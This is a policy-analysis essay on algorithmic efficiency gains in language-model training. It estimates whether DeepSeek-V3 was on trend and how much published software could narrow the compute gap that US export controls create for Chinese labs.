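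Some evidence suggests that they were wrong too. In early 2025 Anthropic corrected the writer Ethan Mollick, telling him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model (quoted in Willison, 2025). Kaplan's statement doesn't directly change the estimates in the table, because none of them uses models from 2026. His statement also comes from a company with an interest in appearing efficient, and Anthropic has not published the exact compute for each model.

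The labs themselves can do better than outsiders, but their figures may not mean what a restricted lab would want them to mean. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how companies probably arrive at the "10x/year" gains that people in the field have heard rumours about. His invented example goes as follows:

1. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026.
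2. It works out that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model.
3. It divides 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 and reports a gain of about 3×.

If some of the new algorithms work better in larger runs, this figure overstates the gain for a lab whose compute has not grown. At the 2025 scale, a 10^25 FLOP run with the new algorithms might match only a 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP run with the old ones, a gain of 2.5×. A restricted lab with a fixed stock of chips should use this smaller number.

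### Byrnes's sceptical reading

Byrnes thinks the learning algorithm itself has improved at a much lower rate than any of these figures. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he credits the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction with large gains, but puts the gain from everything else since 2018 at less than 10× in total, or about 30% a year. He allows up to 3× for mixture of experts (including DeepSeek's refinements), less than 1.5× for five smaller changes, and another 2× for techniques that earlier studies left out. He counts better data separately and agrees that it matters, but doesn't know how much.

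Byrnes relies on Gundlach and colleagues to explain the 2024 study's estimate of 3× a year. They attribute most of the measured gain to a few changes that help more at larger scale. If labs adopt one such change and then only make their training runs larger, the efficiency estimated by a statistical model will keep rising every year without any new inventions.

Byrnes tests his account on nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a factor of 600 in seven years. He suggests this might be 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from running the hardware more efficiently and 8× from better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the FLOP needed, together by 40×, or 1.7× a year. That is near the bottom of Ho's 80% interval. But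 the split is a guess that he chose to fit his account, so it shows only that the slow rate is possible. GPT-2 was also much smaller than V3, and progress may be slower at that size.

A reader's comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* puts the gain from a single recent optimiser, Muon, at about 2×, and describes a gain of more than 10× on a test of everyday reasoning without distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes, who argues that the field overestimates progress, raised his own total from 3–5× to 10× after comments from readers. That is a large correction, but 10× in eight years is still far slower than 3× a year.

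### Turning a gain into months

Despite this uncertainty, a yearly rate is useful because it translates an efficiency gain into time. If software progress is r a year, the field improves by a factor of r^(t ÷ 12) in t months. Setting this equal to a gain g and solving for t gives:

months of progress = 12 × ln g ÷ ln r

A doubling is worth 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.099, or 7.6 months, at 3× a year. At 10× it is worth 3.6 months.

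| Gain | At 2× a year | At 3× | At 6× | At 10× | At 50× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25× | 3.9 months | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 1.5× | 7.0 months | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2× | 12.0 months | 7.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 4× | 24.0 months | 15.1 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| 11.5× | 42.3 months | 26.7 | 16.4 | 12.7 | 7.5 |

The faster the field improves, the less time a given efficiency gain represents. A doubling represents a year of progress at the slow end of Ho's interval and about two months at the fast end, so uncertainty about the rate can matter more than a fairly large error in the gain.

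The formula also works for code that saves GPU hours without saving FLOP, because a lab that gets twice as much work from its chips can do twice the training. The formula gives the time software progress alone would take to produce the same gain. If competitors' physical compute also grows by a factor of h each year, their effective compute grows by r × h each year, so r × h replaces r and the time is shorter. If software efficiency triples and physical compute doubles each year, a 2× gain equals 4.6 months of growth, compared with 7.6 months from software alone.

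### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that V3's low cost was unremarkable for its date. If costs fall by about 4× a year, he reasoned, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o should by then cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was also worse than those two models, by a factor he put at 2 on the scaling curve, meaning the American labs could have matched it with half the compute. Multiplying 4 by 2 gives 8, so he considered it "totally normal" if V3 cost about 8× less than American models developed a year earlier.

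Amodei then argued that the real difference was no larger than that. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, not the billions people were quoting. He concluded that V3 was on trend at best, and that it was unusual for a Chinese company to be the first to demonstrate the expected saving. He did praise DeepSeek's engineering, particularly its handling of the KV cache and use of mixture of experts.

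His rate of 4× is a guess. He assumed that progress had sped up from 1.68× a year, the rate implied by Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 16 months. He also noted that the older figure left out hardware and how efficiently labs use it, so his 4× may cover more than the FLOP-based estimates do. Byrnes suspects that it also counts some hardware gains twice. At 4× a year, seven years of progress would multiply efficiency by about 16,000, which Byrnes finds impossible to reconcile with the known techniques.

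The dates also make 8× look somewhat generous. Amodei wrote that Anthropic trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before his essay and that DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December. That puts the two runs 7 to 10 months apart, as he says elsewhere in the essay. At 4× a year, costs fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time. With his factor of 2 for quality, the expected saving is 4.5× to 6.3×.

"A few" tens of millions could mean anything from $20 million to $50 million, or about 3.6 to 9 times V3's $5.6 million. That span includes the expected range, so the corrected figures are consistent with Amodei's conclusion but don't establish it. V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost $30 million and ahead of trend if it cost $50 million, but Amodei declined to give the exact figure.

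Amodei also runs a direct competitor of DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to defend export controls against the claim that V3 had made them pointless. Outsiders can't check the factor of 2 for quality either, because he based it partly on Anthropic's internal tests. Sonnet was also especially strong at programming. None of this makes him wrong, and he knows more about training costs than almost anyone who disputed them, but he had an interest in all three numbers his argument rests on.

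### The same test with other reference models

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to repeat the test without relying on a competitor's claims. V3 came out five months after Llama and took about 11.5 times less compute to train. Over five months, the compute needed would fall by 1.6× if efficiency grew 3× a year, by 2.6× at 10× a year, and by only 5.5× even at Scher's 60× a year. By this standard V3 was far ahead of the trend, since an 11.5× reduction would take about 13 months at 10× a year and 27 months at 3×.

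OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 21 months before V3, and outside estimates put its training compute at roughly six times V3's. V3 is the better model, so if those estimates are right, its efficiency gain over GPT-4 is more than 6×. OpenAI has never confirmed how much compute it used to train GPT-4.

| Reference model | Time before V3 | V3's saving | Saving expected at 3× a year | At 10× a year |
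|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 to 10 months | 3.6× to 9×, in dollars | 3.8× to 5.0×, including 2× for V3's weaker performance | 7.7× to 13.6× |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 months | 11.5×, in FLOP | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| GPT-4 | 21 months | About 6×, in FLOP, for a better model | 6.8× | 56× |

Compared with Llama, V3 is ahead of the trend at any of these rates. Compared with Sonnet, it is roughly on trend if efficiency grows 3× a year and probably behind if it grows 10×. Compared with GPT-4, it is probably ahead at 3× a year, after accounting for V3's better performance. At 10×, it would be on trend only if matching V3's performance with GPT-4's software would have taken about nine times GPT-4's compute.

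Llama 405B, like Grok 3 in Scher's data, is an awkward starting point because it was less efficient than the best designs available at the time. Meta chose a dense model, which needs more compute, although DeepSeek-V2 had already shown that a large mixture of experts could work. The highest estimate is that this difference in design accounts for 7× of V3's saving. If so, the remaining saving is no more than five months of progress at 3× a year would produce. Much of V3's apparent leap over Llama may therefore reflect how far Meta was from the most efficient design available in July 2024.

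Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are better measures of the frontier at the time, because their developers had strong models and, if Amodei is right, had already found many of the same efficiency gains as DeepSeek. But the evidence about their efficiency is much weaker. A FLOP count for Sonnet would help more than a better estimate of the yearly rate in determining whether V3 was on trend.

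## Whether published software narrows the gap for restricted labs

Whether or not V3 was ahead of the trend, DeepSeek gave much of the software behind it to everyone, including other restricted labs. The argument that such releases offset the export controls rests on five premises:

1. The software makes training or serving considerably more efficient.
2. Restricted labs would not have had equally good software without publication.
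3. The software works on the chips they have.
4. Unrestricted labs gain less from it.
5. The gain is large compared with the gap in compute.

Efficient published software gives a restricted lab an absolute gain, or a rise in effective compute, if the software is new to the lab and compatible with its chips. To catch up with American labs, the lab also needs a relative gain (its absolute gain divided by theirs) above 1×. If its effective compute doubles while theirs rises by half, its absolute gain is 2× and its relative gain is 1.33×.

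### The case for an offset

DeepSeek wrote its communication code for the H800's slow links, so the code is better suited to the hardware that many restricted labs own than to an American lab's newest chips.

Sharing also prevents duplicate work. Suppose five Chinese labs would each spend 500,000 GPU hours learning to train with 8-bit numbers. If one of them publishes a working method, the other four save a total of 2 million GPU hours, about three quarters of what DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took. The leading American labs publish little, so they probably repeat a good deal of one another's work.

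Software for Huawei's Ascend chips could matter even more, because it adds to the chips a lab can use. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving and R&D in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If a Chinese lab divides 10,000 Nvidia chips the same way and then moves all its serving to Ascends, it doubles the Nvidia chips available for research and training, from 5,000 to 10,000. DeepSeek may be doing roughly this. Liang reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026) that this many could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current serving and much of its post-training.

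### What restricted labs would have had anyway

There is good evidence that the software yields a sizeable gain. DeepSeek's systems code made V3's training an estimated 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast, the model's mixture-of-experts design probably saved at least half the arithmetic, and outsiders who used DeepSeek's serving libraries got up to 5.2 times the output. But these are raw gains over older software. Publication adds only the counterfactual gain, which is the part a lab would not have had if the software had stayed unpublished.

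DeepSeek gains almost no effective compute from its own releases, because it had the software before publishing it. V3's low training cost is therefore not evidence that publication helps restricted labs. That evidence has to come from other labs, such as Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax.

The counterfactual gain also shrinks with time. If a release makes a lab's chips twice as productive, and the lab's own engineers would have steadily reached the same point over a year, the gain is 2× on the first day, 1.41× after six months and gone after twelve. To keep benefiting from publication, a lab needs a steady supply of new releases.

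Labs can also catch up when nobody publishes the method. OpenAI disclosed little about how o1, the first reasoning model, worked. Several labs still built their own reasoning models within months of its release, sometimes with several times less training compute, as Anson Ho points out in his April 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Ho lists other ways knowledge spreads, including gossip between researchers and people changing jobs.

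In a rebuttal to Dario Amodei published in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, an anonymous Chinese engineer argues that any team with enough capital and engineering skill could have reached DeepSeek's level in 2024 or 2025. If that is right, DeepSeek's releases gave good Chinese teams little that they would not soon have had anyway. But the engineer also credits AI progress in general to open papers, open code and shared engineering practice. Both claims can be true, because every restricted lab would be far behind without any open publication, but might have lost little if one company had withheld its code.

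Chinese developers turn to open software when the controls tighten. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often developers forked repositories related to language models (made their own copies to modify). Around major US policy announcements, weekly forks per repository rose by 0.143 for repositories associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was greatest around export controls on advanced chips. Forks show that developers wanted the software, but they don't measure how much compute it saved.

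Jin and colleagues also found that after the 2022 controls Chinese research shifted towards saving compute, such as by compressing models and serving them more efficiently. This weakens the case for a large gain from published software, because labs under that pressure would probably have developed more of it themselves if it had not been published. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim caution against taking this point too far. They argue that scarce compute encourages efficiency but also limits experiments, and that if having less compute led to better ideas, poorly equipped startups would lead the field.

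### Which chips the software works on

DeepSeek's 2025 libraries run on Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, but much less carries over to Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek trains its models with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the Ascend 910C does not support natively, according to Cunningham. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, of which 430,000 will be 910Cs. The newer 950 series supports the format, but most of this year's 950s have slow memory and are designed for reading prompts.

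The production code that DeepSeek released for Ascend chips in December is for serving models, the task in which those chips compare best with Nvidia's. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Ascends in serving but eight to ten in training frontier models, where all the chips in a cluster must keep exchanging updates.

Labs can still train on Ascends, and the delivery company Meituan has shown how much of the published work helps them. Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. It used widely published ideas such as mixture of experts and multi-token prediction, but it could not use the code that makes them fast on Nvidia chips. It also had to invent a way of spreading part of the model across the cluster, and it designed its own network layout, which it says raised throughput by about 30%.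 Meituan did not name the chips. Cunningham infers from their small memory that they were probably Ascend 910Bs or something similar, and finds Meituan's claim technically plausible, though LongCat is weaker than the leading models.

Good software releases for Ascend chips could be especially valuable because the existing software is poor. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. According to Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, developers for years tuned their serving software for Nvidia chips and then spent a lot of time adapting it to Ascends. A lab that can copy DeepSeek's solutions avoids some of that work.

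Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 production to have the arithmetic capacity of 880,000 H100s. If better software made all those chips 20% more productive, China would gain the equivalent of 176,000 H100s. That is more than twice the capacity of Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts at 81,000. The gain is also less than 1% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in the same year.

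### What American labs gain

Amodei argues that labs put the savings from efficiency gains into better models, and keep spending at least as much on training as before, because smarter models are so valuable. He expected both American and Chinese labs to apply DeepSeek's innovations to multi-billion-dollar models. Lin and Heim agree that companies with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips can use the same discoveries to train even stronger models. Ho writes that a ten-fold compute gap stays the same size if both sides benefit equally.

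The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on what software American labs had before publication. Amodei, Lin and Heim all allow that these labs may already have made the same discoveries and kept them private. Suppose an American lab has ten times as many chips as a restricted lab and software that is twice as good, so its effective compute is 20 times as large. If someone then publishes software as good as the American lab's, both labs have equally good software and the gap falls to tenfold. The gap stays the same only if the release is as new to the American lab as to the restricted one.

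American labs can also use what DeepSeek publishes. TechNode reports that DeepInfer supports Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. American labs can read every Chinese paper without publishing anything in return. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Each leading American lab therefore has its own secret methods plus whatever Chinese labs publish.

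Ho examines whether labs with less compute could compensate by inventing methods faster, copying other labs' methods, or training on stronger models' outputs, which is called distillation. He thinks they are unlikely to invent faster, because experiments need compute and the richest labs can also pay for the best researchers. Copying helps, but labs with more compute can copy too, and a lab that understands a new method still needs perhaps three months for a new training run while its competitors move ahead. He considers distillation the most promising option and guesses that it narrows the gap several-fold. But distillation depends on access to American models, which DeepSeek's published code does little to provide.

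Some methods, possibly including mixture of experts, give larger efficiency gains at larger scale. Publishing such a method can widen the gap between two labs if neither lab already knew about it, because the lab with more compute gains more from it.

### Reaching a capability and leading the field

Supporters and critics of the offset argument often have different outcomes in mind, and a model by Pilz and colleagues helps separate them. In the model, a lab's performance depends on how much it spends on compute, and better hardware and algorithms raise performance at every level of spending. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this improvement. The access effect is that any given level of performance takes less compute, so more labs can reach it, which helps labs that are behind. The performance effect is that any given amount of compute yields better performance, which helps every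 lab, including the leader.

Suppose a model becomes good at finding security flaws once a lab trains it with 10^25 FLOP using current software. A restricted lab can train with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and an American lab with 3 × 10^25, so only the American lab can build such a model. Published software then makes both labs four times as efficient. The restricted lab's run is now equivalent to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP with the earlier software, so it can build the model too. The American lab's run is equivalent to 1.2 × 10^26, which may give its model abilities that no earlier model had. The American lab still has ten times as much effective compute, but the restricted lab gets the security capability sooner than it would have without the published software.

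In this example, the software defeated the controls if the US government wanted to keep that particular capability out of China, but did not undermine them if the aim was to keep American labs ahead. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its 2023 rules by citing the military uses of advanced AI, which suggests concern about particular capabilities. Amodei cares mainly about who leads, and wants to keep China from getting the millions of chips that he thinks the most powerful systems will need.

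Pilz and colleagues describe situations in which a lead is worth less or more than the compute gap suggests. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling, so labs with little compute can catch up. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, which leaves little to gain from a better one. In direct contests, such as trading against another firm, a small advantage can bring most of the reward. With the same software, a restricted lab could therefore be good enough for one military use and far outmatched in another.

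The paper's basic model assumes that all labs have equal access to efficiency improvements, keep their spending constant and use only models they have trained themselves. Later sections relax all three assumptions. In practice, the largest developers have raised their spending fastest and kept some of their advances secret, both of which increase their lead. Releasing a model's weights reduces that lead, because labs with little compute can then use a model they could not have trained.

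### A worked estimate

Nobody has measured the counterfactual gain from published software, but it is possible to see what different assumptions imply. The estimate starts with the raw gain over older software and then keeps only the parts that count:

absolute gain = raw gain^(a × b)

relative gain = raw gain^(a × b × (1 − c))

Here a is the share of the gain that restricted labs would not otherwise have had, b is the share that transfers to their chips, and c is the share of their remaining gain that publication also gives to unrestricted labs. The shares are exponents because efficiency gains multiply. Two 2× gains make a 4× gain, so half of a 4× gain is 2×. In the opening example, a lab with 10,000 chips doubled its output but would have reached 1.6× on its own, so its counterfactual gain was 1.25× and a was about a third.

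All the inputs are assumptions. The "low" column has the values least favourable to restricted labs, which is why the last row runs downwards.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gain | 1.5× | 4× | 10× |
| Share not otherwise available (a) | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Share that transfers to the chips (b) | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Share that unrestricted labs also gain (c) | 90% | 50% | 10% |

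The low raw gain is the bottom of the range for V3's systems code. The middle value combines 2× from such code with 2× from mixture of experts. The high value is roughly V3's whole advantage in loss over Llama 3.1 405B, which is generous because some of that advantage came from training data that DeepSeek did not publish. A transfer share of 30% represents a lab that trains mainly on Ascends, and 100% represents a lab that has only Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. The values for a and c are guesses.

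| Case | Absolute gain | Relative gain | A tenfold gap becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs low | 1.01× | 1.00× | 10× |
| All inputs middle | 1.47× | 1.21× | 8.2× |
| All inputs high | 6.3× | 5.2× | 1.9× |

In the middle case, a restricted lab gets nearly 50% more effective compute from the chips it has, but the gap to American labs narrows by less than a fifth. The lab's gain relative to American labs is 1.21×, which equals about one month of software progress if software improves 10× a year, or about two months if it improves 3× a year.

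The high case is hard to believe because its assumptions conflict. It assumes that restricted labs couldn't develop most of the software themselves and that American labs already have nearly all of it. If several American labs each found the methods independently, good Chinese engineers could probably have found many of them too, as DeepSeek did.

Changing one input at a time, and leaving the others at their middle values, shows which matters most for the gap:

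| Input changed | Relative gain at its low value | Relative gain at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Share not otherwise available | 1.05× | 1.47× |
| Share that unrestricted labs also gain | 1.04× | 1.42× |
| Raw gain | 1.06× | 1.38× |
| Share that transfers to the chips | 1.09× | 1.32× |

The relative gain is most sensitive to the share not otherwise available, but only slightly less sensitive to the share that unrestricted labs also gain. The share not otherwise available also has the largest effect on the absolute gain, by a clearer margin. Varying it changes the absolute gain from 1.10× to 2.17×, while varying the raw gain changes it from 1.12× to 1.91×. These rankings depend on the ranges used, and the ranges for the two shares are wide because there is so little evidence about them. Both shares depend on what labs would have known without publication. Benchmarks of the software can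 only improve the estimate of the raw gain, and raising that from 4× to 10× increases the relative gain only from 1.21× to 1.38×.

Including saved research compute changes the relative gain only slightly. If published recipes let a lab do 1.25 times as many final runs, the middle raw gain rises from 4× to 5× and the relative gain from 1.21× to 1.25×. Published software can also widen the gap. If the methods work better at larger scale, so that American labs gain 20% more than restricted labs from the same release, c is 120% and a tenfold gap grows to 10.8×.

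Closing a tenfold gap completely would require a raw software gain of about 14 million× with all three shares at their middle values, or about 24× with all three at their high values. The 24× figure is more than twice the raw gain assumed in the high case.

### How large the compute gap is

Tenfold is a convenient round number. The actual gap depends on which chips and companies one compares:

| Comparison | Approximate gap |
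|---|---|
| AI compute that has ended up in the US and in China since 2022 | 7× |
| Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and that of MiniMax and Zhipu combined | More than 10× |
| The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Huawei's at Horinger | 14× |
| Compute that Nvidia and Huawei will produce in 2026 | 26× |
| OpenAI's compute in December 2025 and DeepSeek's in July 2026 | 87× |

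The national and data-centre comparisons come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The largest gap, between OpenAI and DeepSeek, is also the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), while the figure for DeepSeek is the 20,000 that Liang reportedly gave investors. The middle relative gain of 1.21× would shrink the national gap from sevenfold to about sixfold and OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek from 87× to 72×.

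In January 2025, Amodei accepted reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips and guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had. Epoch AI now estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024, so he probably underestimated the gap. But he also predicted that the gap would grow greatly, and OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled in 2025. A larger gap makes it harder for software to offset the controls.

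Chips can easily matter more than software. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. By that estimate, smuggling raised China's compute by about half, roughly as much as published software raises a lab's effective compute in the middle case. Legal imports could add more. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, sales of three million H200s in 2026, far more than Washington has approved, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

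### Why a steady lag does not isolate software

Chinese labs trail American labs by months rather than years, despite having much less compute. Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Published software might explain why the lag is so short, but this comparison doesn't show that it does.

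According to Epoch AI, the best models with published weights have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The earlier seven-month figure compared China with the United States, so the fall to four months may come partly from the change of comparison rather than from China catching up. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

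Scores for individual models are also imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But the uncertainty interval for K2.6, 148 to 159, includes the scores of both GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released the same week as K2.6.

Evidence from later in 2026 is mostly opinion. Cunningham reports that Western commentators have called Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 a frontier-class model. He estimates that its pre-training took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming Moonshot used as much text as Meituan did for LongCat. But Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, said early in the year that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

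Even a perfectly measured lag would not show how much published software contributes, because a lab with far less compute can trail by only a short time when the field is moving fast. The training compute of the largest language models grew 4.8-fold a year outside China and 2.9-fold a year in China up to January 2025, according to Epoch AI. If software efficiency also grew 10-fold a year, a lab with a tenth of the compute and equally good software would trail by 7.1 months, almost exactly the average lag that Epoch AI observed, which would leave nothing for published software to explain. If software efficiency grew only 3-fold a year, the same lab would trail by 10.4 months, and Chinese labs would need an additional advantage of about 2× to trail by only seven months.

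Published software is only one possible source of that advantage. Ho guesses that distillation gives a gain of more than 2×, which could explain the difference alone. Chinese labs may also tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, or American labs may hold back stronger models. Either would make the lag look shorter than it is. American labs can also waste compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, about 120 times as much as for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later and scored only two points lower. Much of that difference is probably because Grok 4 was inefficient for its size.

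Ho weakly favours a simpler explanation, that the lag has stayed steady because the overall compute gap has not changed much, though he admits there is too little data on labs' total compute to be sure. If the gap did grow, something must have offset it, but better data, smuggled chips and the shift to reasoning models could each have done so.

The likely effect of published software is also too small to see in these figures. Under the middle estimate and the growth rates above, published software shortens the expected lag by 0.6 to 0.9 months, while the lag Epoch AI measured has varied by ten months.
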